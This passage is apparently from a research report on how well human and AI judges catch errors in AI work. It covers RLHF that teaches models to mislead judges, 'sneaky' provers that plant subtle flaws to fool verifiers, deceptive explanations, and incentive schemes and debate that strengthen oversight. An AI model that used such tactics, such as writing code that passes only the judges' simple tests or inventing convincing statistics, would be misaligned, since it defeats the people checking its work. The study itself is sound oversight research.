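Releases like this could still help measure experts' accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company keeps the papers in a public repository with a procedure for revising them. If mathematicians recorded a verdict on each paper when it came out, testers could score those verdicts against later corrections and Lean proofs. The mistakes would be natural errors by a current model. Testers would have to leave out papers whose Lean proofs the mathematicians had already seen, and they couldn't score verdicts on papers that nobody had examined since release.

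### Programmers reviewing AI code

Programmers can partly check AI work with automated tests, but the tests are often wrong. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared such tests with human reviewers in March 2026. It hired four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes meant to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

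As controls, METR also included 47 human-written changes that the maintainers' own projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who did not know who had written each change, accepted only 32 of them (68%). With so few controls, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%.

Many of the rejections behind the 32% false-alarm rate were mild. Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human changes scored 80% or more. If only the rest count as rejections, the false-alarm rate falls to about 15%. Projects tighten their standards over the years, so a change that was good enough when someone wrote it may fall short now. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, which may have made them more cautious. But some of them may have recognized an old change and approved it for that reason, in which case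 the true false-alarm rate is higher.

METR's data also give a rough catch rate. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. If the tests were right about all of them, the catch rate is 26 out of 27, or 96%. Together with the 32% false-alarm rate, this gives a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about −0.7. These maintainers would be good at separating flawed from sound code, but would lean towards rejecting it. The doctors and radiologists who checked AI work mostly erred towards accepting it.

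Those figures probably overstate reviewers' skill. Code that fails its tests often has an obvious fault, and it matters more how many bugs reviewers find in code that passes. In addition, people wrote all the sound items and AI wrote all the flawed ones, so a maintainer who rejected code just because they disliked its AI style would get a high d′ without finding any bugs. A better experiment would add known bugs to some sound AI changes, check that these still passed their tests, and mix them with unaltered AI changes. Mahmud's hardware experiment did something similar, but with AI reviewers.

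#### The gap between tests and maintainers

METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests, even after adjusting for how often they rejected good human work. METR made this adjustment by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI changes by 68%, their acceptance rate for the human work, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

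The adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for missed errors. Let s be the share of AI changes that deserve acceptance, H the maintainers' catch rate and F their false-alarm rate. If they treat sound AI changes as they treat sound human ones, then

adjusted score = s + (1 − s)(1 − H) / (1 − F)

The score equals s only if the maintainers catch every flaw. Suppose that 40% of the changes deserve acceptance, the maintainers catch 80% of the bad ones, and F is 32%. The adjusted score is then about 58% instead of 40%, which overstates the model's performance and understates the gap between passing tests and writing sound code. Reviewers' accuracy therefore affects such a study's conclusions about the AI, even if the study is meant to measure only the AI.

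Maintainers also rejected code for different reasons. Some changes passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Rejecting code for its style is legitimate, but it doesn't show whether the maintainer can find bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so the acceptance rate could rise from one model to the next without any change in how many bugs reviewers find.

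#### Is the gap widening?

METR also estimated how the gap changed as newer models came out. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. The standard error, which measures how far chance could move an estimate, is 5.5 points. The estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error, and it would usually need to be about twice as large as the standard error to be statistically significant. The gap could plausibly be narrowing slightly or widening by up to about 20 points a year.

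The result also depends heavily on which data go into it:

| What METR counted | Widening of the gap (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for false alarms | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five models, no adjustment | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx project only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn project only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |

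When METR counted only the models that led the field at release, the widening fell to 4.1 points with a standard error three times that size, so this gives no evidence of a trend. On scikit-learn, the gap appears to have narrowed. A single maintainer judged the Sphinx changes, so the steep trend there could partly reflect one person's taste.

The unadjusted figure looks stronger, at more than three times its standard error, but it is larger because the adjustment divides the maintainers' scores by 68%. That raises their yearly gains by nearly half and brings them closer to the gains on the tests. The choice between the two figures depends on whether to trust the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. METR's standard errors don't include the uncertainty in that 68% or in the choice of the five models, although a different five might have produced a different slope.

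Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret as evidence about the maintainers' judgment. If they judged all the code equally well, a widening gap would mean that AI was learning to pass tests faster than it was learning to write code worth merging. If they were getting worse at spotting bad code, they would accept more of it, and the gap would narrow. But the gap could also narrow because the models were writing better code.

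## Do errors become harder to catch as models improve?

Errors probably do become harder to catch in some kinds of work, but nobody appears to have shown this by testing the same human experts on successive generations of models. METR's trend for AI code can't settle the question either. Researchers have instead tested possible causes, usually by changing one thing about a model or about the people checking its work. Most of the judges in these experiments were students, freelancers or other AI models, so the results are better evidence of what could happen with experts than of what has happened.

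### Training for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to get higher scores from the second. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards looking right, and the model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

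Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's work before and after this kind of training. On a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, 10 university students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants didn't know which version had produced an output and never saw the same question twice.

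Readers with no time limit provided the answer key for the reading task, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the programs were correct. Wen and colleagues published the share of wrong outputs that the judges approved, so the catch rates below are 100% minus their figures.

| Task | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
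|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's summary gives the increases in wrongly approved work as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. The approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for wrong answers and from 29.6% to 47.9% for wrong programs, a relative increase of about 60% in each case.

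On the programming task, the judges became worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, rather than just more generous. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4 points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Nearly all the extra approvals must therefore have gone to wrong programs, and the rate at which judges rejected correct programs must have stayed about the same. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the decline.

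In a pilot study, judges had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Afterwards, some of its wrong programs fooled a judge by passing all three to five tests the judge wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also more tangled, which led judges to rely more on those tests.

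Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They found that the original training code cut each story to 482 tokens (the word fragments that models process), although the stories average about 5,000, so in most cases the model could not have known the right answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time. On the programming task, a 384-token limit cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions.

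They then repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer model that could take in a whole story, had it reason before answering, and showed the story to the reward model too. This time, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward model's score. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

This doesn't prove that the bugs caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues made the missing text inaccessible again but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped considerably, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the reasoning step may also have mattered. They did not run the test that would have separated the effects of those two changes, partly because they were short of computing power and time. They also did not repeat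 the part with human judges or the other two experiments. They consider the underlying risk plausible and mainly dispute the size of the effect and the claim that it arose from standard practice.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common among developers with less computing power than the leading companies. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long article. Their paper presents the training as standard but mentions neither choice. The reply fairly describes hurried human feedback, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about how leading companies' models behave.

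The human results still hold despite the critique. People did miss more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded it for sounding right when it had no way of knowing the answer. But it is unclear how often normal training produces such a model. Wen and colleagues themselves found that a model trained on the true answers misled people far less.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) offer separate evidence for this cause in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They followed a small open model, Tulu3.1-8B, through the stages of its training and had three AI judges check its answers to grade-school maths problems. They looked at wrong answers that the judges had accepted when shown only the final answer. Once the judges could read the model's explanations, they caught 71.7% of these errors in the version trained on example answers, but only 60.2% in the version then trained on people's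 preferences. The judges were not human. The two versions also got different questions wrong, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

### Training for correct answers alone

Training that rewards only right answers doesn't encourage a model to be persuasive, but it doesn't encourage it to be readable either. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model this way on grade-school maths. Its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

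Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably for the model's solutions before the training, but became slower and less accurate afterwards. The decline was steepest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

A limit of 45 seconds is very short, even for grade-school maths. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistakes, approving bad solutions and rejecting good ones. Unreadable solutions look suspicious, so the contractors may have rejected more good solutions rather than approved more bad ones. Most people who use AI products now read an answer written after the model has finished reasoning, and that answer may be clear even when the reasoning isn't. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning from the answer as one way to address the problem.

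Their own remedy was to train the model to be easy to check:

1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training rewards the helpful version for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky version for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again, this time on the new solutions as well, and the cycle repeats.

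Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful version's solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. But the helpful version solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A developer competing on benchmark scores might not accept the lower performance.

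The sneaky version became harder to catch. Its early solutions contained several obvious blunders, while later ones contained a single subtle flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. The contractors' accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. The method worked when training the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. A verifier as large as the model it was checking did not become harder to fool, and people found the resulting solutions hard to judge.

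All of this training used problems with known answers. Developers could use it for maths and some programming, but it would be much harder to apply to legal advice or research plans, which have no reliable answer key.

### Fluent wording

Readers often treat good writing as a sign of careful thinking. This worked fairly well with human authors, because people who were confused about the facts often wrote confusingly too. A language model writes smoothly whether or not it is right, so its good writing is not a useful sign. In the reading experiment, the evidence the model made up was sometimes nonsensical before training, but after training it included statistics that made the judges very confident in a wrong answer.

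*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested AI explanations on 589 people and collected 11,780 observations. Explanations designed to deceive were more persuasive than accurate, honest ones. Wrong explanations can therefore be very convincing, but most wrong answers that experts review come from models that nobody has told to deceive. The participants were also deciding what to believe, rather than inspecting work in their own field.

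In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots in three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. Evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also mixed up criteria such as correctness and relevance. But the design is weak for measuring change because both the tasks and the scoring forms changed between rounds.

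If fluent wording were the main problem, rewriting an explanation in a different style should change how well people judge it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with AI judges. They rewrote explanations from three small models as numbered steps, in formal prose and in simpler language, without changing the final answers. They scored the judges on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) that weights right and wrong answers equally.

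On competition-level maths and factual questions, the effects were small and went in both directions. On grade-school maths, all three styles made the judges worse, by 0.015 to 0.08. Simpler language did the most harm for every model, possibly because simplifying an explanation removes repetition that would reveal a mistake through a contradiction. Polishing an explanation can therefore hide errors, but the effect in these tests was modest. The judges improved more consistently when the rewriting added information, for example by marking claims that a stronger model had found to be false. If human experts respond the same way, asking a model to write plainly won't help them much.

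### Rarer errors

Screeners and radiologists tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and reviewers of AI work may do the same as models improve and errors become rarer. There is also an economic reason to expect less careful checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company might respond by delaying a better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

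Suppose a thorough check takes $5 worth of a reviewer's time and always finds any error. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a reward for each output that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who approves everything without looking loses the reward only when the AI has made a mistake. If the AI makes mistakes 10% of the time, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if 10% of the reward is at least $5, so the reward has to be at least $50. If it makes mistakes 1% of the time, the reward has to be at least $500.

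Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this. If p is the AI's error rate and pay rises in proportion to accuracy, then the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least

C / p

where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. Cleverer schemes, such as bonuses for passing a threshold, do not avoid the problem. For any scheme that depends only on accuracy, and for reviewers who don't mind risk, the payment is at least proportional to log(1/p), which also grows without limit. But this lower bound is much gentler. It triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while C / p grows a hundredfold.

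In their solution, the employer makes the AI's output wrong on a small random share of tasks and pays a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. The reviewer's reason to check then depends on how often the employer plants errors, so it remains even if the AI almost never fails.

| AI's own error rate | Pay per output if it depends on accuracy | Average bonus per output if 5% contain planted errors |
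|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $5 |
| 1% | $500 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 |

The last column assumes a $100 bonus for each planted error a reviewer catches. Airports similarly add fake weapons to X-rays. The scheme fails if reviewers learn to recognize the planted errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own past mistakes so that they are harder to spot. If reviewers only approve or reject, someone could also collect every bonus by rejecting everything. In Yin and colleagues' version, reviewers have to supply the right answer.

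The proofs also assume that pay can't be negative, which leaves out some of the reasons professionals check work. A doctor might face a lawsuit, and an engineer might lose a licence. Such a penalty would have to be larger when errors were rarer, but a careful reviewer would seldom incur it, so it need not cost the employer much. Cheaper checking would help too. If better tools cut the cost of a check from $5 to 50 cents while the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the required reward would stay at $50. Cachon similarly says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

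Experiments support parts of this account. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right only 75% of the time were more alert and critical. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. This can be sensible, and they conclude that the best policy is to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones.

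People do not adjust very precisely to an AI tool's error rate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool to win 50 cents. If they expected it to fail as often for them, the chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Between one failure and five, the bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. The bids measure people's willingness to use a tool, so they are only indirect evidence about how carefully people would check its work.

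*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's overreliance on AI to poorly designed rewards. Bonuses that targeted cases where human judgement was likely to add most improved the joint results of people and AI, but they also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 3% of outputs are still wrong after review. If a better AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch only 30% of its errors, only 0.7% are. The people relying on the work are then better off, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful, for example because people now trust the AI with more dangerous tasks.

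### Longer work and unfamiliar mistakes

AI systems can now produce long reports, large programs and whole research papers, but reviewers don't have more time to check them. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 20 pages carefully, and a report contains one error that is equally likely to be on any page. The chance of finding it is 100% in a 20-page report but only 10% in a 200-page one.

The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is nearly 4,000 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read. They used all of their time on both versions of the model. Readers without a time limit had settled the right answers, so anyone who read the whole passage could probably have caught most of the errors. The judges' low catch rates therefore apply to people in a hurry, which includes many reviewers but not all. An organization could also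 put some of the time it saves with AI into longer reviews.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gives several further reasons why errors may become harder to catch. It is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The researchers expect AI agents to do more and more of this work, and argue that people could approve research that contains serious errors even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They do not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

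One reason is that the training for approval described above leaves behind the errors that reviewers didn't notice. Another is that AI agents can make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal) and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model being tested might see the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer could easily miss this mistake because human researchers are unlikely to make it, so reviewers aren't in the habit of looking for it.

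A strange mistake might instead be easier to catch because it looks odd. The file name is obvious to anyone who thinks to check it, and reviewers could add it to a list. Anthis and colleagues' experiment gives a little indirect evidence that odd mistakes don't make people more wary. They expected people to lose more confidence in a tool that failed on simple diagrams than in one that failed on complex ones, because people find simple diagrams easier. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance.

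AI agents also produce more research, which puts pressure on reviewers to work quickly, and the agents' results can share hidden flaws. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, a reviewer could check each paper properly and still be far too confident that the model is safe. This also happens in human research, but agents built from the same model are likely to share more assumptions than ten separate teams. A test that gives experts one output at a time would miss this kind of error.

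Finally, some future arguments may use ideas that no person can follow, even with a longer deadline. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch, so this reason applies to later systems.

### Why judging might get easier

Better models could also make their own errors easier to find. They may explain their work more clearly and make fewer careless slips, which would leave reviewers more time for the substance. In mathematics, they can now supply Lean proofs, which leave experts much less to check. Kirchner and colleagues show that developers can train a model to become more accurate and easier to check at the same time, at least on simple maths.

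Explanations may help some judges more than others. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-style maths problems, sometimes with the model's explanation and sometimes with the answer alone. Explanations did not help the students, who were right 80.9% of the time with them and 83.6% without. AI judges that had to answer immediately were right 84.8% of the time with explanations and 55.0% without. The students could probably work out many of the answers themselves, which the AI judges had no chance to do. Explanations may therefore become more useful to experts as AI work gets beyond what they could do alone, although that is also when experts are least able to notice a false explanation.

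If models made fewer careless slips, reviewers would have fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch on average. The catch rate could therefore fall even if reviewers were as skilled as before.

### The same judges with different models

No published study appears to have given the same human experts work from several model generations and scored their judgments against an answer key. METR had the same maintainers review code from five models, but had no separate answer key for most of that code. Wen et al. and Kirchner et al. had answer keys, but compared versions of the same model at different stages of training.

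The closest experiment used AI judges. Zhu and colleagues gave the same three judges answers from seven models, three of them small and four much larger: Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama4-Maverick and Grok-4. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. The models answered 200 questions from each of five sets covering maths and factual knowledge. On all five sets, the judges tended to have some of the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the most accurate models. They often did best with answers from the weaker OLMo2-7B. The judges recognized right answers about equally well whichever model wrote them, so the difference came from how well they caught wrong ones.

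This is the best available evidence that errors become harder to catch as models improve, but it has serious weaknesses. The AI judges agreed only moderately with the 19 students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The seven models also came from different developers, so the study doesn't compare older and newer generations of otherwise similar systems.

The strongest models leave few errors to judge. A model that gets 95% of 200 questions right leaves judges only 10 wrong answers, probably to the hardest questions, while a model that gets 60% right leaves 80. Mistakes in the answer key also matter most when so few answers are wrong. To deal with both problems, a tester would have to recheck the key for every wrong answer by the strongest models, and compare the models only on questions that all of them got wrong.

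## Does AI assistance make people better judges?

AI assistance makes people better at judging some work and worse at judging other work, and their average accuracy can hide both effects. In a large 2026 study, AI assistance barely changed people's overall accuracy, but it made them much less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

Anyone tracking experts over time therefore needs to record separately how well they judge alone (unaided accuracy) and how well they judge with an AI's help (aided accuracy). If a new assistant finds more errors than the last one, aided accuracy can rise while the experts' own skill declines. With only aided accuracy on record, nobody would notice the decline until the assistant missed something important. Unaided accuracy alone isn't enough either, because it is a poor measure of how well a doctor who always works with an AI judges in practice.

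### AI critics

An AI can help a judge by pointing out possible flaws for the judge to check. Checking a criticism usually takes less skill than finding the flaw. For example, a client who wouldn't think to open a 3D file can still see that the object in it is malformed once someone tells them to look.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether criticisms written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of long passages. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot, and the writer later checked whether other people had found it. People without help from the model found 27% of these flaws, while those who saw up to eight of its criticisms found 45%.

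The model's help also led people to make more invalid criticisms. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), but people with help made more criticisms in total. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. All of these summaries were misleading, so the experiment can't show how often people with help would reject a sound one.

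*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to computer code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code, caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints.

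Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. They wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They raised fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than unaided reviewers. So these reviewers contributed mainly by removing bad criticisms.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Second reviewers who read its objections to such answers lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers who had no objections to read. That comparison favours CriticGPT because it had chosen the answers that got a second look. Some second reviewers may also have believed false objections, and there was no answer key to check them against.

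### Debate

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks one. Each AI could challenge the other's misleading arguments before the judge accepts them. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the honest side should usually win.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which judges answered questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two debaters who had the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. They could show the judge short quotes, which software confirmed were genuine. Other judges talked to a single adviser, who was told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which language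 models did all the arguing.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly student debaters | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |

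In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so even a single adviser who was wrong half the time improved people's accuracy.

Advisers who argue better mislead judges more often when they are wrong. Judges in a study by Michael and colleagues rejected 60% of the wrong answers defended by human advisers and 87% of those defended by GPT-4, which argued much less convincingly. Khan and colleagues then made their models more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and choosing the most convincing one. AI judges became less accurate when they heard from a single adviser and more accurate when they heard two advisers debate. If people respond the same way, debate would keep working as models improve, while advice from a single model would become harder to check.

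These judges lacked only the story. They could follow every argument and rely on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Neither experiment tested judges who have the whole text but can't follow it, as may happen with an advanced proof.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the truth. These conversations were more like consulting a single adviser than watching a debate, so they don't show that debate fails. They do suggest that people who are unsure, and so most need help, are the least able to tell good help from bad.

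### Knowing the AI's answer first

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study began with no strong opinion. But people who review real AI work usually see the AI's answer before they start checking it, and they know that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects their judgement.

In one study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated which answer was right, and then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, which made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Half of the participants also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list did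 not help, as participants who got it scored 73% and the others scored 74%.

Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Ten other people answered the questions using only online research and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's help may have pulled people towards its own level of accuracy, which would help weak judges and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random.

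They attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, but the questions may simply have been hard. Someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have found the same misleading evidence online and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but showing experts both sides is a simple remedy to test.

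In a 2022 experiment, people who could chat with an AI beat both the AI and people working alone. According to a later reanalysis, part of their success on factual questions probably came from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the AI. This works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so the benefit should shrink as models improve.

### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

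Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of AI help on a much larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions with known answers. The questions came from eight datasets, and the tasks included checking facts, spotting unsafe plans and deciding whether an AI had been deceptive. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

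Some raters worked alone. Others had one of two kinds of help:

- **Suggested answers.** Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The order was random, and raters couldn't see which answer the model preferred.
- **Split tasks.** Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

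People answered 62.5% of the questions correctly when they worked alone, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with split tasks. On these figures, the help made little difference.

Shi and colleagues also split the questions by whether the AI had answered them correctly by itself. This gives two conditional accuracies:

q0 = the share of questions people get right when the AI is wrong

q1 = the share of questions people get right when the AI is right

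If a is the AI's own accuracy, people's overall accuracy is

a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0

Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly and Gemini about 63.4%. The q1 values below are calculated from these and the other published figures.

| Condition | q0 (AI wrong) | q1 (AI right) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
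| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's split tasks | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Of 1,000 typical questions, Sonnet gets 653 right and 347 wrong. With its suggestions, people get about 48 more of the 653 right but about 56 fewer of the 347, answering 71 of them correctly instead of 127. The net loss is only 8 questions, or 0.8 percentage points. With Gemini's help, people also do much worse on the questions the model gets wrong, but their gains on the questions it gets right slightly outweigh those losses, so their average rises.

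Better models would make the average even more misleading. If Sonnet were right 95% of the time and people's q0 and q1 stayed the same, its suggestions would raise people's overall accuracy from about 74% to 80%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, people would still be right little more than half as often as they would be alone.

On a set of AI outputs known to be right or wrong, q0 is roughly the catch rate and 1 − q1 is roughly the false-alarm rate. The match is inexact because people working alone never saw the AI's answer and so could not reject it. As with the radiologists, someone might also reject a wrong answer and give another wrong one. Treating q0 and 1 − q1 as the two rates gives a d′ of about 0.4 for people working alone, 0.2 with suggested answers and 0.45 with split tasks. The criterion c rises from about 0.5 to between 0.9 and 1.0 with either kind of help. So both kinds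 of help made people lean much more towards the AI's answer, but only suggested answers seem to have made them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The loss also appeared on a task that closely resembles real oversight. People working alone identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. That share fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with split tasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

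#### Why the help misled people

Offering several answers rarely helped people notice when the AI's preferred answer was wrong, though that was its purpose. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right one on questions about AI lies, and 16% did on a dataset about which of two kinds of reply people prefer. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

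Splitting tasks between people and AI left people little to do on some questions. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People mostly reviewed its work, like the doctors who checked drafted replies to patients.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. Suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions, probably in part because Sonnet could not search the web when it wrote them. An average over eight datasets is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any particular job.

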